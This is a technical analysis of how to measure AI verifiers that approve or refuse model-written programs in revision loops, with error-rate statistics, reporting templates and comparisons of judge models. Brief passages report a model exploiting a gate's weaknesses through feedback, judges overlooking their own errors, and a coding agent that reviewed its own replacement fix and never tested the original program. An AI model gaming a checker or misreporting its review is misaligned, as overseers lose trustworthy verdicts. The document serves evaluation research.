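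The false-accept rates don't show which model is the better judge. Ishay and Lee conclude from them that "Stronger models serve as more reliable verifiers", but a stronger model also writes better programs, which lowers its false-accept rate even if it judges no better. Testing their conclusion would require having each model judge the same set of correct and wrong programs.

### Counting every review

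The rates so far count each run once. A fourth choice is to count every review of a wrong draft, so the miss rate becomes the number of wrong drafts approved divided by the number of those reviews.

In the six-house puzzle, the gate refused a wrong first draft and later approved a correct final output. Counting reviews includes both decisions, while counting final outputs includes only the approval.

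A gate's false-accept rate can be much lower per review than per run. Suppose a gate approves 20% of the wrong drafts it reviews, and a model keeps producing wrong drafts for one task. If the reviews are independent, the chance that the gate has approved a wrong draft is 20% after one review, 49% after three, 67% after five and 91% after eleven, the most drafts an ASP run could contain.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) gives a per-run figure for questions about medical images rather than code. For each of six models, a verifier judged answers over as many as five turns, and the model saw the verdict and explanation before answering again. By the fifth turn, 75.9–98.5% of the runs that started with a wrong answer had received at least one false acceptance. A verifier with a 25% chance of accepting each wrong answer, independently of its other reviews, would accept at least one of five wrong answers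 76% of the time, so the per-run figure can be much higher than the false-accept rate on a single turn.

If every attempt at a task is independent and has the same chances of success, the probability that an accepted output is wrong does not depend on how many attempts came before it. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives this for a loop that retries until the gate accepts. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and *b* the chance that it is wrong and accepted. The accepted output is then wrong with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*).

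For example, if each attempt has a 40% chance of a correct approval and a 10% chance of a wrong one, the false-accept rate among approved outputs is 20%, however many attempts are allowed. The per-task rate rises from 10% with one attempt to 15% with two, and approaches 20% as fewer runs end without approval.

Lu and colleagues tested a similar prediction with 144 pairs of solver and verifier models. The improvement from repeated sampling matched the one predicted from precision more closely with ten attempts than with three. However, their solvers generated each answer from scratch. In a revision loop, each draft responds to the last rejection, so the assumption of independence no longer holds. Hegazy and colleagues warn that a model can use the feedback to find drafts that exploit the gate's weaknesses, so a gate that is reliable on single drafts may be less reliable in a loop.

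### Why reviews need a complete log

The published ASP figures allow only a rough estimate of the miss rate per review. Every revision follows a refusal, so the mean revision counts imply about 390 refused drafts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,300 for DeepSeek V3. If all the refused drafts were wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved about 11% of the wrong drafts it reviewed and DeepSeek V3 about 4%.

These are minimum values, because the denominator should exclude any correct drafts that V3 refused, and excluding them would raise the rate. The values also count refusals of programs that did not compile as successes for V3, though these programs are easy to refuse when clingo has printed an error message. A model that writes many such programs can have a low miss rate per review and still approve most of the programs that run but give a wrong solution.

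A reliable figure requires a log of every round, with the draft, the checker's result and the gate's decision. Someone then has to run the reference check on the refused drafts as well as the approved ones, because otherwise there is no way to tell whether a refusal caught an error or rejected a correct draft. Hegazy and colleagues' method also needs a set of past runs with a correctness label for the proposal in every round.

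Labelling every draft can take a lot of work. V3, for example, would need labels for thousands of refused drafts as well as its 667 approved ones. Labelling a random sample of the refusals takes less work and is enough to estimate how many were wrong, provided the log contains every refusal. Recording whether each draft compiled also allows a separate miss rate for the errors that are harder to notice.

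### How precise the ASP rates are

Ishay and Lee report no confidence intervals for their false-accept rates, but the counts are enough to calculate them. The table uses the Wilson method, a standard choice for proportions that Cuadron and Gupta also use. For a proportion *p* among *n* outputs, with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

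| Model | False-accept rate | 95% interval | Calculated miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1% | 3.9–6.6% | 82% | 71–90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.8% | 7.1–10.7% | 83% | 74–89% |
| o4-mini | 12.4% | 10.5–14.7% | 74% | 67–80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13.9% | 11.8–16.2% | 68% | 61–74% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37.3% | 33.7–41.1% | 43% | 39–47% |

The miss-rate intervals do not account for unapproved outputs that may have been correct. They are widest for the Gemini models, which had the fewest wrong outputs.

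The counts do not show whether o4-mini or DeepSeek R1 has the lower false-accept rate. R1's rate is 1.4 points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.6 points lower to 4.5 points higher. If the true difference is 1.4 points, a tester would need about 8,700 approved outputs from each model for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Two models' false-accept rates can differ detectably even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini overlap slightly, but the interval for their difference runs from 0.9 to 6.4 points, which excludes zero. The rates therefore support ranking Gemini 2.5 Pro lowest, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, then o4-mini and R1 together, then V3.

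A paired test, such as the McNemar test that Li and colleagues used, can be more sensitive when models attempt the same problems. For the per-task rate, it considers only the problems on which exactly one of the two models approved a wrong program. R1 had 11 more wrong approvals than o4-mini, which would be statistically significant only if there were at most 25 such problems. R1 would then have to have approved a wrong program on at least 112 of the 119 problems where o4-mini did. The published totals do not show the overlap, but one that large is unlikely.

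These intervals are probably too narrow. They are calculated as if the 1,000 problems were independent, although problems from the same task set resemble each other, and as if the reference check made no mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta account for similarity between tasks by resampling whole software projects instead of single tasks when they calculate their intervals. For a per-review rate, the equivalent is to resample whole runs, because the drafts within a run often share the same error.

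## Counting runs that end without approval

A run that ends without approval has no approved output to score, so anyone reporting results must decide how to count it. In the ASP study, 466 of the 5,000 runs ended this way, 333 of them with DeepSeek V3. The decision greatly changes V3's results but barely affects Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

### Why runs end without approval

Ishay and Lee's runs ended without approval for the four reasons described earlier: no solution, a failure to compile, a timeout or the model's refusal to approve. They do not publish a count for each reason. The closest evidence is their breakdown of wrong final programs on the grid puzzles and SudokuBench, from the runs with the longer guide. Of V3's 187 wrong programs, 63 had no solution, 53 did not compile, 26 timed out and 45 gave a wrong solution. About three-quarters therefore gave the model no solution to approve, compared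 with half of the wrong programs from the four reasoning models.

Other loops can also fail because software cannot read the gate's verdict. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), where language models checked the output of other models, 9.7% of about 193,000 outputs received no label because the checking model failed. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of models as judges, still lacked about 3.3% of its verdicts after two rounds of retries. Some of the longest outputs came close to the judges' length limits, which cut off or garbled the judges' responses. Missing verdicts may therefore be more common on long or complicated programs.

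Services outside the loop can fail too. Farrag (2026) tested six models as reviewers of short programs in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* When credit with the access service ran out, Farrag collected the last 967 answers from GPT-6 Luna through a different tool. This avoided losing those answers, but their setup differed from that of the earlier ones.

The table shows where the fault usually lies and what to check before blaming it.

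| How the run ended | Usual source of the fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The last program has no solution | The model that wrote it | Whether the task has a solution |
| The last program does not compile | The model that wrote it | Whether the right compiler and libraries are installed |
| The last program times out | The model or the test equipment | Whether a known correct program finishes comfortably |
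| The gate refuses every draft | The model or the gate | Whether any refused draft was correct |
| Software cannot read the verdict | The gate | Whether the reading software is too strict |
| A connection, account or checker fails | The test equipment | Whether the program itself crashed the checker |

In the ASP system, the same model writes and judges the programs. Its refusals to approve a program still count as gate decisions, because a wrong refusal is an error in judging the program, not in writing it.

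Timeouts are the hardest to classify. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyse pathogen genomes, counts them as wrong answers because experts using the correct methods finish well within the limit. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the limit itself affected results on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for coding agents, where more than half of failed trials were timeouts. A longer limit closed a 20-point gap between harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) running GPT-5.4. When the researchers repaired the benchmark, they raised overly tight limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution needed.

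Faulty timing software can also make correct programs fail. Farrag found that an existing test program counted process startup time toward its time limit, so many correct programs failed their own tests on a busy computer. Shen and colleagues' translation system responds to a timeout by reducing large numbers in the test settings. This may let a correct but slow program pass, but the program may then be approved on a smaller test than planned.

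A faulty gate can prevent approval whatever the model writes. Yin and colleagues examined checking programs written by nine models and found that 87.9–96.0% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. A loop that used such a program as its gate would always reach its revision limit.

### Three ways to count them

A tester can leave unapproved runs out, count them as failures or count them as abstentions, meaning that the system gave no answer. The ASP counts give these results:

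| Treatment | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 62.7% right | 94.9% right |
| Count them as failures | 41.8% right | 93.9% right |
| Count them as abstentions | 41.8% right, 24.9% wrong, 33.3% no answer | 93.9% right, 5.0% wrong, 1.1% no answer |

**Leaving out runs that end without approval** hides how many there were and which tasks they came from. V3's false-accept rate covers 667 problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's covers 989. V3's set is probably easier, because the missing problems probably come mostly from the task sets it found hardest. Runs that reach the revision limit raise the average number of revisions, and V3 averaged 7.76 on Mystery Blocksworld, where its accuracy was 13.7%, and 6.93 on SudokuBench, where it was 21.7%. It averaged just over three on the large grid puzzles and the skeptical questions, where its accuracy was about 70%.

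The same problem affects tests of judges. After leaving out empty and unreadable outputs, *AgentJudgeBench* had verdicts on 98.9% of the records for Llama 3.3 70B but only 89.6% for Qwen3-32B. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) excluded 1.51% of outputs, but warns against relying on the agreement score alone to judge a model that rarely gives a readable answer.

**Counting unapproved runs as failures** keeps every task in the denominator but hides the difference between a wrong program and no program. V3's failure rate of 58.2% combines 249 wrong approvals with 333 runs that delivered no program. A user who receives no program knows to try another model or write the code by hand, but one who receives a wrong program may use it. This method also attributes failures caused by lost connections and faulty gates to the model.

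**Counting runs without approval as abstentions** separates wrong programs from missing ones but hides why a program is missing. A model that stops because it detects that a problem is hard is counted the same as one that fails to fix a syntax error in ten revisions. Abstentions can also appear to use no compute, although runs that reach the revision limit use among the most.

A study can exclude some unapproved runs and count others as failures if it reports how often each outcome occurred. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* leaves refusals out of its pass rate and counts timeouts as wrong, but it reports the shares of correct, incorrect and refused runs, so readers can calculate a pass rate that includes refusals.

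The same event can improve one measure and worsen another if a study counts it differently in each. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, a crash on a trick solution improves a checking program's miss rate, as noted earlier, but worsens its rejection rate, because a crash does not count as a rejection. When checking programs did not accept a correct solution, they explicitly rejected it in 57.1–100% of cases, depending on the model that wrote them. The rest were crashes, timeouts and other missing decisions.

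### Correct outputs that the gate did not approve

An unapproved output can still be correct. The first column below shows Ishay and Lee's published accuracy, recalculated so that each of the 1,000 problems has equal weight. The second counts only correct outputs that the model approved.

| Model | Correct | Correct and approved | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 93.9% | 0.9 |
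| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 89.6% | 0.4 |
| o4-mini | 84.1% | 83.9% | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 82.2% | 80.8% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 48.9% | 41.8% | 7.1 |

If every unapproved run had counted as wrong, the two columns would match except for differences between trials. V3's gap is about 71 problems, or 21% of its unapproved runs. This suggests that the researchers scored the last program even when the model had not approved it, and that some of these programs gave the right answer.

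Two details of the study support this explanation. The researchers scored unrevised first drafts for comparison, so their software can score programs that no gate has approved. The prompt for putting solutions into plain language also includes instructions for when clingo finds no solution or reports an error, which should rarely happen with an approved program. The paper doesn't state the scoring rule, so anyone who relies on these figures should check it in the released code.

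Differences between trials could also contribute, because the accuracy figures average three trials while the approval counts seem to come from one. That could explain the small gaps but probably not V3's. If the counts come from one of those three trials, and V3 had its lowest scores in that trial on every task set except BoardgameQA, the published standard deviations limit the shortfall on those sets to about 30 problems. To account for the other 41, V3's BoardgameQA score in that trial would have to be about 20 points below its average.

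Some of the 71 answers may also be correct by chance. The skeptical, credulous and BoardgameQA questions each have three possible answers, so a faulty program can be right about a third of the time.

If all 71 were correct, V3's miss rate would rise from 43% to 49%, because the gate would have caught 262 wrong outputs instead of 333.

The gate sometimes correctly rejects an output that the reference check marks as correct. The reviewers Farrag tested rejected 16.0% of programs labeled correct when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag then checked the rejected programs against their written requirements and found real defects in many of them. With corrected labels, the false-rejection rate fell to 5.9%. A tester should therefore examine a sample of rejected outputs by hand before counting them as false rejections.

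### Selective generation

Some systems abstain deliberately. In selective generation, the system outputs a program only if its confidence is high enough and otherwise returns "I don't know". Evaluating such a system requires both the error rate among the programs it outputs and the share of tasks for which it outputs one, because the error rate alone favours a system that outputs programs only for the easiest tasks.

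The method of Jeong and colleagues limits the error rate while answering as many tasks as possible:

1. The model writes programs for a calibration set, a collection of tasks with trusted solutions.
2. A fuzzer, a tool that generates varied inputs, runs each trusted solution and records its outputs as tests. A program counts as correct if the results show with high confidence that it would pass at least a chosen share of such tests.
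3. Each program gets a confidence score, by default the average log-probability that the model gave to its tokens. Another version also uses the share of separate tests that the program passes.
4. The method finds the lowest score threshold that keeps the estimated error rate within the target. A lower threshold means more answers.
5. On a new task, the system outputs the program if its score reaches the threshold and otherwise abstains.

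Step 4 does not rely on the observed error rate alone, because a small sample could look good by chance. Suppose *n* calibration programs reach the threshold and *k* of them are wrong. The method requires:

*e* + *U*(*k*, *n*) ≤ target error rate

Here *U* is an upper confidence limit on the error rate, and *e* allows for tests that pass incorrect programs. In the main experiments, *e* was 5%, and the guarantee had to hold with at least 90% probability over the choice of calibration tasks. The guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks, so it may fail if users start asking for a different kind of program.

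These are the average results for GPT-4o:

| Task set | Target error rate | Error rate answering everything | Error rate with abstention | Tasks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 30% | 43.1% | 22.4% | 33.7% |
| MBPP | 40% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 99.6% |
| HumanEval | 30% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 16.4% |
| Mercury | 30% | 17.0% | 16.5% | 99.8% |

On APPS, the method roughly halved the error rate but answered only a third of the tasks. On HumanEval, it abstained on 84% of tasks even though answering everything would have met the target, probably because HumanEval has only 164 problems, which puts the upper confidence limit well above the observed error rate.

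When the method finds no threshold that meets the target, it returns the one with the lowest error bound. This happened with CodeLlama 13B, and Jeong and colleagues attribute the failure to confidence scores that predicted correctness poorly.

A revision loop has no such guarantee, because nobody has tuned its approvals to a target error rate. The same two figures still describe it well. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more problems than V3 and had a lower error rate, so V3's abstentions did not make it the more reliable of the two.

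### What a wrong approval costs

Whether a loop is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Suppose each correct approval is worth one point, each wrong approval costs *c* points and each unapproved run counts as zero. The ASP counts then give these totals:

| Model | Total | *c* = 1 | *c* = 5 | *c* = 10 | Total turns negative above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 939 − 50*c* | 889 | 689 | 439 | *c* = 18.8 |
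| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 896 − 86*c* | 810 | 466 | 36 | *c* = 10.4 |
| o4-mini | 839 − 119*c* | 720 | 244 | −351 | *c* = 7.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 808 − 130*c* | 678 | 158 | −492 | *c* = 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 418 − 249*c* | 169 | −827 | −2,072 | *c* = 1.68 |

If finding and fixing a wrong program takes twice as much time as a correct one saves, V3's total is −80, so using its approved programs is worse than not using the loop. Gemini 2.5 Pro's total stays positive until finding and fixing a wrong program takes almost 19 times as much time as a correct one saves.

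The break-even cost is the number of correct approvals divided by the number of wrong ones, so it depends only on the false-accept rate. Unapproved runs do not affect it because this example deducts nothing for them. Deducting a quarter of a point for each one's computing and waiting time would lower V3's break-even cost from 1.68 to 1.34. Deducting as much as for a wrong approval would lower it to 0.72.

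By the same calculation, releasing all 333 of V3's unapproved programs would add 71 points and subtract 262*c* if 71 of them are correct. That helps only if *c* is below about 0.27, so it is better to withhold them for most uses.

### A reporting template

A report should give the number of runs that ended in each way before it gives any rates. The template below uses the ASP results for two models. Where the published data leave a figure uncertain, a range shows the best and worst cases.

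| Item | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved and correct | 418 | 939 |
| Approved and wrong | 249 | 50 |
| Ended without approval | 333 | 11 |
| – no solution | not published | not published |
| – did not compile | not published | not published |
| – timed out | not published | not published |
| – refused by the gate | not published | not published |
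| – unreadable verdict | not published | not published |
| – service failure | not published | not published |
| Approval rate | 66.7% | 98.9% |
| False-accept rate | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Per-task rate | 24.9% | 5.0% |
| Miss rate | 43–100% | 82–100% |
| Final outputs wrong, approved or not | 24.9–58.2% | 5.0–6.1% |
| False-accept rate on problems both models approved | 36.3–38.0% | 0–7.6% |

Causes can be counted only if the loop saves them when a run ends. For example, the translation system in *Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX* (2026) marks a run as aborted after five failed repair attempts and saves a report with the full repair history and the last unresolved error. A run with several problems should be counted only under the one that ended it, so that the counts add up to the number of runs started.

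The ranges for the miss rate and the final outputs come from assuming first that every unapproved output was wrong and then that every one was correct. Labelling a random sample of these outputs would narrow the ranges. If a range is already narrow, the missing labels matter little. Missing verdicts made little difference in Farrag's study, where reviewers rejected correct programs more often when asked for an explanation and a fix. The increase was 5.6 points with missing verdicts counted as rejections and 5.4 points with them counted as acceptances.

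The last row compares the models on the same problems. V3 approved 667 and Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 989, so both approved at least 656 of the same problems. Among these shared problems, V3 had at least 238 wrong approvals and Gemini had at most 50. V3's higher false-accept rate therefore cannot be due only to a different set of problems.

The published totals are not detailed enough for closer comparisons. For example, either o4-mini or DeepSeek R1 could have the lower false-accept rate on the problems that both approved. A file listing how each model's run ended on every problem, and whether its output was correct, would give the exact rates.

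## Why false-accept rates differ between models

The claim by Ishay and Lee that stronger models are more reliable verifiers rests on false-accept rates from 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 37.3% for DeepSeek V3. Each model approved only programs that it had written itself, so its rate mixes three possible causes:

- how often its drafts are wrong
- how well it spots errors
- how convincing its errors are

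Ishay and Lee say V3's rate points to weakness in both writing and verifying, but their counts can't show how much each contributes.

### What draft quality can explain by itself

The formula given earlier for the false-accept rate shows how much depends on the drafts. With *c* as the share of drafts that are right, *m* as the miss rate and *t* as the share of right drafts approved (one minus the false-rejection rate), it is:

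false-accept rate = (1 − *c*)*m* / [*ct* + (1 − *c*)*m*]

A gate that accepts 95% of correct drafts (*t* = 0.95) and 30% of wrong ones (*m* = 0.30) has a false-accept rate of 3.4% when 90% of the drafts are correct. The rate rises to 32%, a more than ninefold increase, when only 40% are correct. The observed rates in the ASP study differ by a factor of about seven.

Dividing the wrong approvals by the right ones separates the two influences:

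wrong approvals / right approvals = [(1 − *c*)/*c*] × [*m*/*t*]

The first factor describes the drafts and the second describes the gate. A gate with *m*/*t* = 0 catches every error. At *m*/*t* = 1, a gate approves wrong drafts at the same rate as right ones, so its approval gives no information about whether a draft is right. The gate in the example has a ratio of 0.32.

The next table shows the results of applying this same gate to the first drafts of all five ASP models. The first-draft scores are averaged with equal weight on each of the 1,000 problems, so they differ from the averages reported earlier.

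| Model | First drafts correct | False-accept rate with the identical gate | Observed false-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 11.1% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.0% | 17.4% | 13.9% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 29.9% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40.6% | 31.6% | 37.3% |

For four of the five models, the identical gate predicts a rate within six points of the observed one. The observed rates are therefore weak evidence that the models judge differently. The fit does not prove that these four judge equally well, because the values of *t* and *m* are assumptions and the loop also judges revisions.

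The exception is o4-mini, whose first drafts were about as accurate as V3's but whose false-accept rate was a third as high. Since o4-mini repaired nearly all of its many compile errors, the drafts it later approved were much better than its first ones. It may also be a better judge than V3, but the counts are not enough to determine this.

Differences in judging alone cannot explain the gap in false-accept rates between V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A gate that approves every draft has a false-accept rate equal to the share of drafts that are wrong, 1 − *c*, which is 13.9% for Gemini's first drafts. If V3's drafts were that good, its false-accept rate could reach 37.3% only if it approved wrong drafts at a higher rate than correct ones.

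### Wrong programs from stronger models pass more tests

The miss rate depends on which model wrote the drafts as well as on the gate, although the formula treats it as a property of the gate alone. A fixed test suite shows this because it runs the same tests on every model's code. Two studies of such suites seem to contradict each other.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used the standard tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the gate and larger test suites as the reference check. Each model generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. Among the programs that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. This relation was close to linear across several model families, and tasks with poor tests accounted for most of it. For some weak models, the programs that passed were right less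 often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues released and found that wrong programs from stronger models pass the standard tests more often. On HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between this share and model accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP.

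The two papers measure different rates, although Iyengar presents this result as a replication because both report that accuracy correlates with the "false positive rate". For their main result, Stroebl and colleagues divide the number of wrong programs that passed by the number of all programs that passed, which gives the false-accept rate. Iyengar divides it by the number of all wrong programs, which gives the miss rate. An example with Iyengar's two miss rates and invented accuracies of 10% and 90% shows how both findings can hold. In the example, every right program passes because the larger suites include the standard tests.

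| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs | 200 | 1,800 |
| Wrong programs | 1,800 | 200 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 27 | 62 |
| Miss rate | 27/1,800 = 1.5% | 62/200 = 31% |
| False-accept rate | 27/227 = 11.9% | 62/1,862 = 3.3% |

The stronger model's wrong programs are about 20 times as likely to pass the verifier as the weaker model's, but it writes so few of them that its approved programs are still more reliable. This could reverse on harder tasks. If the stronger model's accuracy fell below about 70% and the verifier still passed 31% of its wrong programs, it would have the higher false-accept rate.

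Miss rates probably differ because a weak model's wrong programs often fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's fail only on unusual ones. Stroebl and colleagues examined ten wrong programs that had passed the standard tests and found several faults that only unusual inputs expose. One program, which was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the tests contained only whole numbers. Another could not handle an empty list.

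*Variation in Verification* (2025) describes a similar effect when language models judge written reasoning. Strong models carry an early mistake through consistently, so the solution looks sound, while weak models more often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier to notice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a verifier without access to reference answers whose miss rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models it judged got stronger.

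Gates that score answers can compensate for this if their threshold is adjusted. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which produce such scores, on mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B more often than wrong answers from the 8B version. After Iyengar adjusted the threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's right answers passed, only nine did, which is what chance would produce. Test suites that return only pass or fail have no threshold to adjust, nor do models that write PASS as a verdict. Anyone who replaces the model that writes the drafts therefore has to measure the gate's false-accept rate again.

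### Judges given the same programs

A tester can isolate judging by giving several models the same programs to judge. Farrag gave six recent models a set of short Python and Java programs, 424 labelled correct and 612 with known bugs. When asked only for a verdict, the models approved 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of the correct ones. Correcting labels lowered the false-rejection rate to 3.7%.

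The reviewers differed widely in how many correct programs they rejected:

| Reviewer | False-rejection rate, before label corrections |
|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% |

These differences would barely change a false-accept rate. With a miss rate of 1.0% and 40% of drafts right, the formula gives 1.5% for a gate as lenient as GLM 5.3 Flash and 2.0% for one as strict as GPT-6 Luna. The stricter gate would mainly cause extra revisions and risk replacing correct drafts.

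Farrag's experiment repeats one from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), which used five earlier models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Those models approved 11.5% of the buggy programs and rejected 41.9% of the correct ones, on average. Farrag's reviewers approved 6.8% and rejected 14.9% on the same programs with the same scoring. Newer models therefore seem to judge better, although the sampling settings also changed.

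The further drop from 6.8% to 1.0% came with Farrag's audit, which removed faulty labels and added the Java programs. For example, 28 programs had been labelled buggy even though they differed from correct ones only in indentation, which the prompt told reviewers to ignore. Under the original labels, a reviewer that followed the prompt and approved these programs had made an error.

Larger models also rejected fewer correct programs than smaller models from the same developer. When the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, and Qwen 3.8 Flash rejected 18.4%.

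More capable reviewers did not always show better judgement. A coding agent running GPT-6.2 Astra approved none of 157 buggy HumanEval programs but rejected 18.2% of 143 correct ones, about twice the six reviewers' average on that set. The agent ran code in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so it never tested the original.

Known bugs in short functions may also be easier to spot than the errors that remain in a model's own drafts. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight older models judge functions written by people and by the same eight models. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, approved 50% of the Java functions that failed their tests and 72% of those that passed, so its *m*/*t* was 0.69. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B approved 79% of the failing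 functions and 82% of the passing ones, a ratio of 0.96, so its approval carried almost no information. This study differs from Farrag's in both the models and the type of error, so comparing the two cannot show which matters more.

VerifierBench covers a wider range of recent models. Yin and colleagues had 19 models write checking programs for the same 222 tasks and ran the programs on the same 4,993 solutions. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21.1–70.2% of correct solutions and rejected 79.2–96.3% of wrong ones. The last column below applies the formula to a set in which half the solutions are correct, and counts a wrong solution as approved unless the program rejected it.

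| Model that wrote the checking programs | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Calculated false-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 6.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 16.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% | 35.6% |

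The first and last rows are the extremes among all 19 models. Differences in judging alone can produce a spread on identical solutions almost as wide as the one in the ASP study. Gemini 2.5 Pro is last here, although it had the lowest false-accept rate of the five ASP models. Writing a checking program is a different task from reading clingo's output, but the contrast shows that a low false-accept rate in a loop is weak evidence of good judging.

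How well a model works as a judge also depends on the software around it. Yin and colleagues score a judge by adding the percentage of correct outputs it accepts to the percentage of incorrect outputs it rejects, then subtracting 100, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores zero. Running Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code instead of the study's standard harness raised this score from 54.0 to 66.2. Running GPT-5.6-sol in OpenAI's Codex lowered it from 52.9 to 26.2.

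### Errors that the writer and the judge share

A model that misreads a task while writing a program may misread it the same way while judging the result. In one VerifierBench case, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checking program for a task about closing a credit-card account. The program's list of permitted operations left out a harmless query that the task allowed. The sample solution that the model wrote to test the program also lacked the query, so the test could not expose the omission. The program rejected all nine valid solutions. In a revision loop, the same kind of repeated mistake can lead a model to approve a program that omits a requirement.

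Different models also tend to approve the same wrong answers. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. On average, the models approved 50.7% of them. A third of the wrong answers were approved by at least six of the eight models, compared with about 15% expected if the models had erred independently.

Adding more judges helps little when their errors overlap this much. On the mathematics problems, a majority vote over nine randomly assigned calls raised the approval rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ratio *m*/*t* rose from 0.54 to 0.56, so approvals became slightly less reliable. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same vote reduced approvals of wrong answers by a quarter and increased approvals of right answers by 7%. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which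 nine frontier judges were worth only about two independent votes.

Judges may be especially lenient toward their own errors. *Verification Mirage* tested this on medical image questions using only wrong answers, so every approval was a mistake. All six judges approved their own errors more often than other models' errors, even after a regression accounted for each judge's general leniency and for differences between the models that wrote the answers.

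Lu and colleagues studied 37 models on puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. They found that models that solved more problems also approved more wrong answers from themselves and related models, but slightly fewer from unrelated models. Models also approved more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

One explanation is that strong models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. If a model misses an error in this first check, it is likely to miss it again in a second.

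These findings are evidence against the claim that stronger models verify more reliably in a loop where the model judges its own work. A stronger model may judge other models' programs better but still miss more of its own errors. However, the judge in the ASP loop sees the solver's output, while the judges in Lu and colleagues' study saw only the problem and the answer.

The evidence on code is thinner. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) asked models to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that had passed a weak test suite. It scored them by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored 0.639 on its own programs and 0.786 on those of a much smaller model. As the paper stresses, the two sets contained different programs. The gap may exist because MiMo's errors are harder for any judge to spot, rather than because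 MiMo is lenient toward its own code.

A model's preference for its own work can also be justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models prefer their own answers more, but largely because those answers are better. Models still preferred their own wrong answers mainly on problems they solved badly, where a revision loop's accuracy depends most on the verifier. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias.

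Using a different model as the judge removes a model's leniency toward its own errors but can add false alarms. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), 187 of the 1,995 incorrect objections raised by reviewers from other model families (9.4%) appeared to come from the reviewer's training data, though this count relies on an unvalidated keyword search. Most of these 187 objections claimed that a feature or tool used by the writer did not exist. The choice of reviewer also mattered. The best and worst combinations of different models were 8.3 points apart, compared with 6.9 points across all single-model setups.

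### An experiment that separates the causes

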